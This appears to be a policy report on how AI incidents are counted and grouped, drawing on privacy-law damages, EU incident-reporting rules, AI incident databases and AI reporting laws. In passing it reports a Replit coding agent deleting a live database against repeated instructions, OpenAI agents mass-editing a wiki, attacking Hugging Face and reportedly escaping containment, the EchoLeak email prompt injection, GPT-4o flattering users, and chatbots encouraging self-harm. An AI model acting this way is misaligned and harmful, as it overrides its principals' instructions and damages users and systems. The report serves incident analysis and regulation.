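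The lawsuits have continued, and some still involve large sums despite the amendment. Bilyk (2026), in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*, reports that potentially thousands of truck drivers can proceed with a class action against Union Pacific. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, describes a class action that could cost Apple $32.5 billion, nearly twice White Castle's estimate. That equals 6.5 million awards of $5,000, so a company with enough users can owe billions even if repeated scans of the same person aren't counted separately.

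### When repeating an act takes no effort

Penalizing each act makes the most sense when each act requires a new decision. A shopkeeper who cheats ten customers had ten chances to stop, and a penalty for each sale gives him a reason to stop after the first. White Castle made one decision, to install the system without asking for consent, and the number of scans then depended on how often employees needed to use their computers. An employee who logged in ten times a day would have had a claim ten times as large as that of a colleague who logged in once, although White Castle learned nothing more about her from the other nine scans.

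Penalties can grow very large when each act counts as a violation. The dataset of edits that OpenAI's agents made to the German wiki contains 14,666 edits. At a hypothetical penalty of €1,000 per edit, the total would be about €14.7 million, even though a moderator could delete the text.

Another drawback of counting acts is that someone has to prove how many there were, usually from the company's own records. A company that expects to pay for each logged act has a reason to keep poor logs, but engineers need good ones to find out what went wrong.

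The main drawback of counting people is that once a company has scanned an employee's finger without consent, the next thousand scans add little or nothing to what it owes her. The plaintiffs in Clay's case argued that the amendment removed the financial incentive for companies to stop. Brennan replied that any change to damages affects how companies behave, and that this does not make it a change to people's rights. His reply answered the legal question, but he did not dispute that the incentive had weakened.

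Companies still face some pressure to stop. Courts can order a company to change its practice, and continuing after a warning could turn a negligent violation into a reckless one, which would raise the damages from $1,000 to $5,000. But that increase can happen only once, and further scanning after it doesn't add to what the company owes.

Counting by cause would reduce the total further, because White Castle's decision to install the system would be one violation. The maximum penalty would be $5,000, or about 53 cents for each of the 9,500 employees. Treating related losses as one can work in insurance because the size of the loss stays the same, but when the penalty per violation is fixed, combining violations removes nearly all of the money.

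### €1,000 for each wrong charge

Suppose a law set a penalty of €1,000 per violation. The same counts would then give very different penalties for the invented billing agent, which overcharged 12,000 customers by €40 a month for two months. The table also shows the penalties if the provider left the faulty update in place for a year.

| One violation is | Penalty after two months | Penalty after a year |
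|---|---|---|
| a charge | €24 million | €144 million |
| a customer | €12 million | €12 million |
| a deployment | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| the update | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| *Customers' total loss* | *€960,000* | *€5.76 million* |

If each charge counts as a violation, the penalty is 25 times the customers' loss, however long the fault lasts. That ratio depends on how the agent divides up its bills. If it sent four weekly invoices with a €10 error in each instead of one monthly invoice with a €40 error, the customers would lose the same amount, but the penalty for the first two months would rise to €96 million.

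If violations are counted by customer, the penalty is severe at first and then stops growing. The provider owes €12 million after the first month of billing. Leaving the update in place for another month costs customers €480,000 more but adds nothing to the penalty. A rule like the one in Illinois, which lets victims claim their actual loss if it is greater, would not increase what the provider owes for the first 25 months, because a customer who loses €40 a month would not yet have lost more than €1,000.

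Counting violations by update makes the penalty trivial. If the law did not also require refunds, a provider could pay €1,000 and keep €959,000 of the overcharges.

A larger penalty per update could suit this case but not others. A penalty of €1 million per update would be about right for a firm whose agent overcharged 12,000 customers, but it would ruin a small firm whose agent overcharged four. Some AI safety statutes set a maximum and let the court choose a lower amount. This lets the court adjust for size, but the court needs the kind of guidance that Overstreet found missing.

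It might work better to count one violation per affected customer for the original fault, then add a penalty for each day the provider leaves it unfixed after learning of it. The number of invoices the agent sent wouldn't affect the total. Because this would give the provider a reason not to look for faults, the daily penalty would probably have to start when a reasonably careful provider would have noticed the fault.

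## Rules that group small incidents in network security and medical devices

The Illinois privacy law did not specify whether each repeat scan of a finger was a new violation, and courts were still working out the consequences eighteen years later. Some regulators have tried to avoid this kind of dispute by deciding in advance when several small failures count as one incident.

### Twice in six months

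Companies that run important digital services in the EU must report significant incidents to a national authority. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines "significant" for cloud computing services, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other kinds of provider. One way an incident qualifies is by costing the provider more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

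Article 4 covers incidents too small to count as significant on their own. They "shall be considered collectively as one significant incident" if "they have occurred at least twice within 6 months", have "the same apparent root cause" and together pass the financial threshold. The Commission reasons that a provider that keeps having the same small failure may have weak security, and that the losses can become large.

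With the six-month window, one bad habit can't be used to group years of separate failures together, as it can under "originating cause" wording in an English insurance policy. The drawback is that the rule never groups failures from a fault that recurs every seven months.

A more serious limitation is that the rule adds up only the provider's own financial losses. Repeated incidents that each make one person slightly ill do not become significant together unless they also cost the provider enough money. Anthropic's 20 false visa applications would not have counted as significant under this rule, and neither would 2,000 of them if they had cost the company little.

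### Banks and listed companies

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which covers the financial sector, has the same six-month window and also requires "the same apparent root cause". Recurring incidents count as one major incident if together they meet the ordinary criteria, which include the number of clients affected and the length of the disruption as well as costs above €100,000. A major incident must affect a critical service and usually has to pass at least two of the thresholds.

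Suppose a bank's payment app fails six times in six months for the same reason, each time for five hours and for a different 2% of customers. Each failure exceeds the two-hour limit for a critical service, but if it passes no other threshold, it is not major on its own. Together the failures affect 12% of customers, above the 10% threshold, so the bank has one major incident to report. If the same 2% of customers lose access every time, the answer is less clear, because the regulation does not specify whether a customer can count more than once.

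Banks must check for recurring incidents every month, and digital providers every quarter. The smallest financial firms are exempt. The financial rules also define an incident as "a single event or a series of linked events" (European Union, 2025). A bank can therefore combine failures either by treating them as linked events within one incident or by reporting separate incidents together.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2023), considered a much broader duty for publicly listed companies. It first proposed that they disclose minor cybersecurity incidents that together became important to investors, even if the incidents had little in common. Companies objected that they would have to keep and analyse records of every trivial event. Some suggested combining only incidents with the same attacker or the same vulnerability, or only those from the past year or two.

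The SEC dropped the proposal and widened its definition of a cybersecurity incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". Its two examples were the same attacker making many small attacks on a company and several attackers exploiting the same vulnerability. The definition was still in force in June 2026, according to *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* in the Code of Federal Regulations. However, the *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* on the SEC's website asks the SEC to withdraw the disclosure duty that relies on the definition.

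The American definition has no fixed time window or minimum number of events, and the size of the loss matters only insofar as a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. This makes it harder for companies to avoid the rule through lucky timing, but it leaves them to decide what "related" means. The SEC's two examples would also group AI incidents quite differently. If a developer counts as the attacker, the first could join everything its agents do to one company. The second could join break-ins by different developers' agents that exploited the same flaw.

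### Three refunds of €320,000

Suppose the invented billing agent's provider refunds the customers of all three firms, and its turnover is high enough for the €500,000 threshold to apply. Compensation to customers counts as a loss under the network-security rule, so the provider loses €320,000 on each deployment, which is below the threshold. The three losses total €960,000, which is above it. Because the incidents happened within 60 days and had the same root cause, the faulty update, the provider must file one report.

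The provider would have to file one report whether it counted the update or each customer as an incident. If the update is a single incident, its cost of €960,000 is above €500,000 without applying Article 4. If each customer is a separate incident, Article 4 combines the 12,000 losses of €80 into the same total. By contrast, the insurer's payment ranged from nothing to €760,000 depending on the unit.

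For a smaller provider with a turnover of €6 million, the threshold falls to €300,000, and each deployment is a significant incident by itself. Article 4 combines only incidents that are not significant individually, so this provider could have to file three reports, while a larger one has to file only one.

The result also depends on who pays the refunds. If each firm refunds its own customers, each loses €320,000 and may not know about the other two. Article 4 adds up incidents only within a single company, so possibly nobody would have to report. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with AI incidents, because the warning signs can be scattered among cloud providers, developers and the companies that build on their models, and none of these companies can see them all.

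The rule also covers incidents that are "capable of causing" a large enough loss. Thousands of valid refund claims would seem to fit that description, even if the provider refused to pay them and argued that it had lost nothing.

All of this assumes that a billing error is a security incident. The definition used by the European Commission (2024) covers an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services. An incident does not need an attacker, since the same regulation also requires providers to protect their systems against technical failures and human error. The provider could still argue that integrity means that nobody has altered data without permission, and that the agent had permission to write invoices. A regulator might reply that an invoice with the wrong amount is corrupted data, whatever the cause.

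The financial-sector regulation is a little more specific. Its test is whether an unauthorised modification has made data "inaccurate or incomplete". The SEC generally regards an accident as unauthorised, though its example, a company accidentally exposing customer data, is a more conventional security failure.

The billing error is probably a security incident if the update corrupted the stored prices, but probably not if the agent had the right prices and did the sum wrong. The customers lose €80 either way, so an AI regulator would do better to borrow the counting rule without its definition of an incident. It is also unclear whether the rule covers providers of billing agents, although one that sells its agent as an online service might count as a cloud provider.

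### Counting uses as well as faults

The network-security rule works only when someone has noticed at least two separate incidents. When harm is gradual, people may not notice them, because each small fault can look like bad luck. The EU's medical device rules deal with this by using the frequency of faults.

Medical device manufacturers normally have to report every serious incident individually. A serious incident is roughly one that led, or could have led, to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. Article 87 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) lets a manufacturer send periodic summary reports instead if it has found the root cause of similar incidents involving the same type of device and the authorities have agreed to the arrangement. The manufacturer then doesn't have to write a separate report each time a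 known fault, such as a battery failure, recurs. Unlike a list of mechanisms, the summaries can still show how many times the fault occurred.

Article 88 of the European Union's medical device rules requires manufacturers to submit a trend report when minor incidents show "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" that could upset the balance between the device's risks and benefits. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft guide, says manufacturers must document the expected frequency, the thresholds, the statistical method and the observation period, then compare actual incidents with those figures.

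Suppose the manufacturer of a medicine pump expects two slightly late doses in every 10,000 uses. The expected number of late doses is this rate multiplied by the number of uses.

| Month | Uses | Late doses | Expected | Late doses per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100,000 | 26 | 20 | 2.6 |
| February | 100,000 | 28 | 20 | 2.8 |
| March | 100,000 | 30 | 20 | 3.0 |
| April | 200,000 | 40 | 40 | 2.0 |

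Even if the pump is no worse than expected, some months will have more than 20 late doses. If the faults are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and 30 or more would occur by chance in about 2% of months with 100,000 uses. A manufacturer that investigates only results with a probability below 1% would investigate a month only if it had at least 32 late doses, so it would not investigate January, February or March. But the whole quarter had 84 late doses, when the manufacturer expected 60. Chance alone would produce 84 or more in about one quarter in 500.

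The quarterly rate shows that the pump has become less reliable. A patient who received one late dose would have little reason to complain, and a manager who looked at one month at a time would see nothing wrong. Raw counts can also suggest a fault where there is none, as in April, which had the most late doses of any month although the pump was working exactly as expected.

The choice of observation period matters as much here as the choice of unit does elsewhere. A slow decline can go unnoticed if the period is too short, but lengthening it delays the alarm. The baseline matters too, because a manufacturer that sets it generously will seldom have to report anything. One that resets it each year to the previous year's figure could let a device get slightly worse every year for a decade without reporting it.

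Baselines are especially hard to use for AI agents because the models change so often. If each new version gets its own baseline, a version that fails more often than the last will not register as an increase. The Medical Device Coordination Group faces a similar problem with older devices that the rules on trends don't cover, and recommends including their faults when their design is similar to the newer device's. An AI developer could likewise compare a new model with its predecessor on the same kind of task. For a billing agent, the comparison should be per invoice rather than per run, since engineers may divide the new model's work into runs differently.

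### Linking runs to one cause

To apply any of these rules to agents, a provider needs records that show which runs belong together. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's complete inputs and outputs, the time, anonymous identifiers for the user and session, and the exact version of the model and the software around it. An investigator can use the version to find all the incidents involving the same system, then check a log of changes to each version to see whether the trouble started with an update.

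For the billing agent, these records would show that the wrong charges at all three firms came from the same version and began after the same change. The version alone would not be enough, because the agent's correct invoices would have come from it too. An investigator would also want records of the tools the agent used, in case the fault was in an accounting program that all three firms had connected to it. Related European Commission rules require digital providers to have a way to correlate logs and, as far as feasible, to synchronise the clocks on different systems.

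Providers may not keep the logs long enough to identify recurring incidents. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. A provider that deletes logs after 30 days but checks for recurring incidents once a quarter could easily lose the evidence of the first incident before it looks for a second.

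Storing logs for longer costs money and puts users' privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases. A provider could also delete the content of a conversation early and keep only the time, version and tools for six months. Those details would usually be enough to notice a pattern, but perhaps not to explain it.

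Even complete logs may not reveal the root cause by the time a report is due. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues point to contributing factors including the email itself, software that failed to filter it, and possibly the model's failure to distinguish an attacker's commands from a user's. Suppose ten companies had each received a different malicious email. There would be ten root causes if each email counts as a cause, but only one if the cause is the failure to filter them. Microsoft's public statements did not explain in detail why the assistant complied.

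The word "apparent" in the two European rules is useful because it lets a provider group incidents on the evidence it has. OpenAI did not know for certain which changes had made GPT-4o flatter its users, but it could see that the behaviour had followed an update. Medical device manufacturers, by contrast, generally must identify the cause before they can switch to summary reports. The stricter standard makes sense because a manufacturer that guessed wrong would send summaries in place of individual reports that the regulator needed. Under the network-security rule, a wrong guess leads at worst to an unnecessary report.

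A provider that does not investigate will find few apparent causes, which is a drawback of relying on them. Under the network-security rule, the reporting period starts once the provider has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has happened. For recurring incidents, that certainty depends on someone noticing that the incidents are connected. The quarterly check limits the delay, but a provider could still discover the connection almost three months after the second incident.

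Allowing corrections makes it easier to report before the cause is certain. A listed American company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC lets it state which required details it does not yet know, but it must add each one within four business days of learning it. Digital providers in the EU must likewise reclassify events when new information warrants it. The billing agent's provider could therefore report one incident at three firms, then report one firm's overcharging separately if it turned out to have a different cause. To do that, it would need to have recorded each firm's losses and dates separately from the start.

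## How AI incident databases draw the line around an incident

A company that groups its own failures under the EU's network-security rules can check its logs, but the editors of public AI incident databases usually have only news articles, court filings and company statements. When a new article arrives, they have to decide whether it describes an incident already on file. The main databases define an incident in fairly similar words, but they make this decision in very different ways.

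### Four definitions

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls this definition "eventy" because something has to have happened before editors can record it. The OECD's wider definition, in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, includes "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm. If the harm is only plausible, the OECD calls the case a hazard.

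AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, defines an incident more narrowly, as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and causes or could cause harm (quoted in Sidhu and colleagues). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of the four, a catalogue of agent failures and weaknesses. It counts "registry records", and a record can cover an event, a campaign, a coordinated security advisory or a single vulnerability.

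Taken literally, the definitions differ on whether gradual harm counts as an incident. For example, 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Under the OECD's definition, this could be a "circumstance". AIAAIC could hardly list it as an incident because it isn't sudden, but might list it as a controversy. The AI Incident Database would need an episode that its editors could identify.

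None of the four short definitions specifies when two reports describe the same incident. The OECD, for example, accepts a "series of events" without specifying what has to connect them. Whether two reports are treated as one incident depends on editors' rules and, for the OECD's monitor, on software.

### Reports, issues and variants

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source, such as a news article, and several reports can belong to one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to add a new report to an existing incident if it concerns the same underlying event, even if it describes additional victims or announces a lawsuit. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, there is still one incident.

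Some reports describe a danger but no specific event. After a backlog of these reports had built up, the editors created a second category in 2022, the "issue", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. A paper showing that a model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack counts as an issue. So does a study that finds a harmful pattern but no identifiable cases. A real and widespread harm can therefore be left off the list of incidents because nobody can point to a particular instance.

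A third category is the variant, a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident, has similar causes and does similar harm. Editors need a shortcut like this because they write up incidents by hand, and a popular system can repeat one mistake thousands of times. If editors don't know which system was involved, Atherton and McGregor advise them to link the two events as related instead.

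Suppose a newspaper reports that the billing agent overcharged one firm's customers, and a month later another newspaper reports the same at a second firm. The second firm's case meets all three conditions for a variant. But if the first newspaper had found all three firms at once and traced the errors to one update, an editor would probably have recorded a single incident. How the errors are recorded therefore depends partly on how journalists found them.

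The editors also have a rule for near misses. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the editors count it as near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, they usually don't, because a built-in safeguard has worked as designed. By this rule, wrong invoices would be an incident if a clerk at one of the firms happened to notice them, but not if the provider's own checking program stopped them. This keeps routine errors from filling the database, but it also hides how often faults reach the last safeguard, which engineers would want to know.

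### Cases that resisted the rules

After reviewing more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues described several kinds that did not fit the idea of a single incident, including disinformation campaigns. A campaign can consist of many fake posts on several platforms and keeps changing. The editors recorded some Russian operations as whole campaigns but gave a separate entry to one fake video of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, because there was enough reporting on it alone. Journalists often merge such events into one long story and lose the details that would separate them.

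The current guide, dated October 1, 2026, lets editors record both the campaign and one of its parts if the part has its own useful date, victim, method or consequence. Editors should not create a record for every post or transaction. This would work well for the German wiki, which the AI Incident Database lists as incident 1668, with three reports attached. Editors could add a record for the flood of requests to Vanderbilt University, which had a different target and method, without adding one for each of the 14,666 edits. But anyone who adds up the records counts some harm twice.

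Car crashes were also difficult to divide into incidents, because reports on groups of crashes often lack the technical details that would distinguish one from another. The database has separate entries for individual Tesla accidents, including a pile-up in a tunnel after a car braked suddenly, but a single entry for a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. A well-documented crash with no deaths can therefore count as much as a dozen fatal ones.

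The guide seems to have changed how the database classifies harm to society at large. The database includes a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues explained that the editors chose to index such cases as incidents, though it was unclear whether any one viewer had been harmed. Today an editor would probably file the same study as an issue, because it reports a pattern without identifiable events. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes its criteria as "adaptive", with a growing set of rules. Adding rules is reasonable in a new field, but it makes older and newer records harder to compare.

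Dates are now more consistent. Atherton and McGregor rank six kinds of date. The day of the harmful event comes first, followed by the date of the first harm in a continuing episode. For the Dutch benefits scandal, an editor would look for the first documented wrongful decision and would not need to know when the algorithm entered the process. Their guide has no rule for when an incident ends.

### How the OECD's monitor groups the news

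The OECD's monitor leaves these decisions to software. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. The OECD's *Event Registry data* defines an event as "a collection of news articles covering the same news". A language model then discards events unrelated to AI harm, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models also classify each article, and the event takes the majority classification. For example, if two of three articles are classified as hazards, so is the event.

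Next, another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles. The software compares the summary with those already in the monitor, picks the ten most similar, and asks a model whether any of them belongs with the new summary. If none does, the software adds a new incident to the monitor.

The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The AI Incident Database follows nearly the opposite rule and counts a lawsuit two years later as another report on the same incident. The four-day window fits poorly with the timing of press coverage, because analysis, lawsuits and official findings often come out months after the first story.

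The four-day limit doesn't explain the monitor's duplicate entries for the German wiki, since both are dated September 4. The mistaken dates they give for the edits may explain it. One OECD summary says 2024 and the other says 2023, so a model comparing them could easily treat them as different events. Perhaps the news articles gave a month without a year, and the model that wrote the summaries filled in the wrong year.

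The OECD entry from two days later has the opposite fault, since it combines the wiki episode with the Hugging Face attack. The attack already had two OECD entries of its own, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated July 31, and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 6. That makes at least five entries for two episodes. The monitor's unit is really the news story, and by September reporters were covering the two episodes as one story.

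Software processes about a thousand AI-related events a day, far more than human editors could read, and applies the same procedure to all of them. A few duplicates matter little to someone who wants to know what the press is reporting this week.

### Demonstrations and real harm

Kumar and colleagues grouped their records by hand. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. A malware campaign gets one record however many people downloaded the malware. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of real harm.

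Each record also shows whether anyone was harmed. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The deletion counts as realised harm, while EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, counts only as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
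|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that a researcher or company disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Counting all 487 records as harmful incidents would overstate the number of harmful incidents by a factor of more than two and a half. The share of records with realised harm also depends heavily on which sources publish reports. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved realised harm. One security website was the first source for 75 of those records, none of which involved realised harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

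Kumar and colleagues warn that one record may stand for a single victim or for thousands. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how the dangers look. Separating demonstrations from harm works against that interest. They also kept a file showing which candidates they merged, so others can check.

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, a proposal from the same month, describes what a report on a compromised agent should contain. With an ordinary AI system, one input and one output may be enough to describe what went wrong. An agent takes many steps, each of which may look harmless, so the paper proposes recording the whole trajectory that leads to the incident. This includes the agent's messages and reasoning, changes to its memory, the tools it had available and those it used, who delegated the task, and its exchanges with other agents.

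Such records would give editors better grounds for grouping events than the similarity of two news stories. If two agents had read the same poisoned document, or one had read the other's message, the records would show the link. For the Hugging Face attack, a log of which agents read the message board would connect most of the 700 runs. The proposal is for attacks on agents, but its contributors note that the same description could be used when an agent does the harm.

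It doesn't settle where a trajectory starts. How much activity to log before and after an incident is still an open question, and one that is especially hard to answer when an attacker gradually plants instructions in an agent's memory.

### Labelling an incident doesn't bound it

Researchers can classify the incidents in a database using three main schemes. The first, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, records harm, separating tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and actual harm from potential harm. The second, called Goals, Methods and Failures, records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that caused the incident. Because outsiders seldom know the cause, annotators mark each label as known or potential.

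The third taxonomy, from MIT, has two parts. One covers causes, including whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The other sorts incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to apply these labels to entries from the AI Incident Database.

In the billing agent example, the harm is a tangible financial loss under CSET's scheme. Under Goals, Methods and Failures, the goal is billing and the failure is a faulty update. In MIT's terms, an AI caused the harm unintentionally after deployment. These labels all apply to a single €40 charge, to one firm's 8,000 charges and to all 24,000, so they can't help an editor decide which of these to count as one incident.

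Long incidents are also harder to label. Paeth and colleagues point out that an incident lasting years may involve several versions of a system, each with its own faults, so a single label for the cause may be wrong for part of that period. Splitting the incident by version would solve this, but the labeling schemes use the database's definition of each incident.

Statistics based on the labels have the same weakness. In MIT's tracker, people caused about half of all reported incidents on purpose. Suppose a database has 100 incidents, 50 of them intentional, and one of the intentional incidents is a scam campaign. If an editor splits that campaign into 51 records, the database has 100 intentional incidents out of 150. The intentional share rises from a half to two thirds, although nobody has committed another crime.

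### Why yearly totals mislead

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD had more than six times as many incidents, although both rely mainly on the news and probably share many sources. Either total could change if the counting rules changed, even if the events stayed the same. The OECD's monitor would probably show fewer incidents if it collected articles about each incident for 30 days instead of four, and the AI Incident Database would show more if it gave more parts of campaigns their own records.

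Mengesha and colleagues examined the problem for one kind of harm, chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They searched both databases for matching entries, then made their own estimate for the United States from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. The last row of the table is one of their estimates divided by the other.

| What one counts | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
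|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Separate individual cases behind those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms that those incidents describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | over 5,000 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users seek support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
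| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Most of the 77 OECD entries were duplicates, follow-up stories about lawsuits, or general articles about the danger. Nearly all of the harms in the fourth row come from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about a survey of harmful chatbot characters. A database that counts each of these two entries as one incident gives it the same weight as one person's death.

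The bottom row moves in the opposite direction from the others. More people received harmful responses in 2025, mainly because far more people were turning to chatbots for support. Each such conversation had become less likely to include a harmful response. Someone who saw only the database totals would conclude that chatbots were getting more dangerous to use.

Mengesha and colleagues first had to define what they were counting. They ask analysts to specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately and compare the trends. In this case they counted conversations, but they could have counted users or deaths instead, and the result might have been different.

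The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users. It may also count a conversation that lasts longer than a week more than once, which is a smaller version of the same boundary problem. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a weight of about 59% to risk per conversation falling while use grew, about 10% to both rising, and 32% to no clear answer. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported.

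Another approach is to use proportions. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents in its monitor is rising, but that their share of all AI news events has stayed stable. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes. Duplicates distort proportions less than counts, provided that the software splits harmful and harmless stories into duplicates equally often. But the share of news doesn't measure risk, because it also depends on how much other AI news there is. If the press wrote twice as much about new AI products, the share would fall even if AI did just as much harm as before.

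### The nearest court tests

Editors and judges face much the same question, and each database's rule has a rough equivalent in insurance law.

| Rule | Nearest court test | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: same underlying event, or a campaign with the same actors, tools, targets and aim | The English "unities" of time, place, cause and intention | A campaign can run for years in many countries, and one of its parts can also have a record |
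| AI Incident Database: variants | The "series of similar causes" in the World Trade Center policies | The system must be the same, and variants remain distinct events |
| OECD: "event, circumstance or series of events" | An "originating cause", which can be a continuing state of affairs | The definition names no link between the events |
| AIAAIC: "sudden" event | Early policies for injury "caused by accident" | Potential harm is enough, but the event must become public |
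| Agent Incident Registry: one record per campaign or vulnerability | The cause test | A vulnerability counts without any loss, and a later attack through it can be a second record |
| *Beyond Predictable Paths*: a trajectory of steps | New York's unfortunate event test | The steps can be months apart |

The OECD's software departs from the OECD's own definition. It joins stories whose summaries are alike, which is close to the test that the UK Supreme Court rejected in the case of the Turkish and Moroccan resorts, when it found that a striking similarity was not enough. The software's four-day window resembles the 72-hour clause in Sky's insurance policy, but the clause covered damage within 72 hours, while the window depends on when the press reports an event.

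None of the databases consistently applies the effects test, which counts one incident per victim. The AI Incident Database comes closest, because its editors often prefer separate records when reporters have independently documented different victims. Applying the test to every victim would require a list of them, which the press almost never has, though a company paying refunds does.

Courts also have to choose a single count, because the insurer must pay a definite sum. If a judge counted both a campaign and one fake video within it, the insurer would pay twice for the same loss. A database editor can keep a record of each, and readers can use whichever is more helpful.

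## What AI reporting laws treat as one incident

An AI developer has to decide within days whether a campaign is one incident or fifty, because the answer may determine whether it must report to a regulator. The main laws are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under each law, whether a company must report depends largely on how much harm an incident does, but none has a general rule for telling one incident from two. In Europe a single death is enough to require a report, so how a company counts incidents mostly affects how many reports it files. In the American states the threshold can be as high as 50 deaths, so how a company counts incidents can determine whether it files a report at all.

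### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, such as a wrong classification or temporary downtime. Under a literal reading, a system that misclassifies 10,000 people has 10,000 incidents, and the draft has no rule for combining them.

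The Commission's account of what makes harm serious still groups some events together. A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights "on a large scale", as when a recruitment system excludes applicants of one ethnicity. One unfair rejection would not be enough, so the unit for these breaches is a pattern. That makes sense, because a single rejection seldom proves discrimination. But the draft does not specify how many rejections make a pattern, and a company that slowly becomes aware of unfair decisions can't tell when its deadline starts.

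Under the draft's test, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The hypothetical billing agent's 24,000 overcharges of €40 would probably fail this test, whether counted separately or together, because they don't stop any property from serving its purpose. The EU's network-security rule, which adds up a provider's losses from a recurring fault, suits that case much better.

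The Act comes closest to a rule for counting incidents in its definition of a "widespread infringement". Roughly, this is a breach of EU law that either harms the shared interests of people in at least two countries other than the one where it began, or is committed by the same operator in at least three countries at the same time and with common features. A faulty system used across Europe could easily meet this definition. However, the European Commission interprets the reporting duty as covering a widespread infringement only if it already qualifies as a serious incident. Spreading across borders therefore shortens the deadline for reporting a serious incident, but doesn't turn many small harms into a single serious incident.

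The draft also adopts the "but for" test, which the UK Supreme Court refused to apply to Covid-19 claims. An incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. Each of the seven developers whose agents together overload a hospital's website could therefore argue that the site would have gone down anyway and that it has nothing to report. (The reference to the harm's concrete form might defeat that argument if the extra agents made the outage longer.)

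### Deadlines, repeats and dates

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to the authorities of the countries where they occurred. It took effect on August 2, 2026, days after the EU postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems, including the rules for identifying them. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the postponement is limited to that chapter. The reporting duty is therefore in force, though arguably it binds nobody until the end of 2027.

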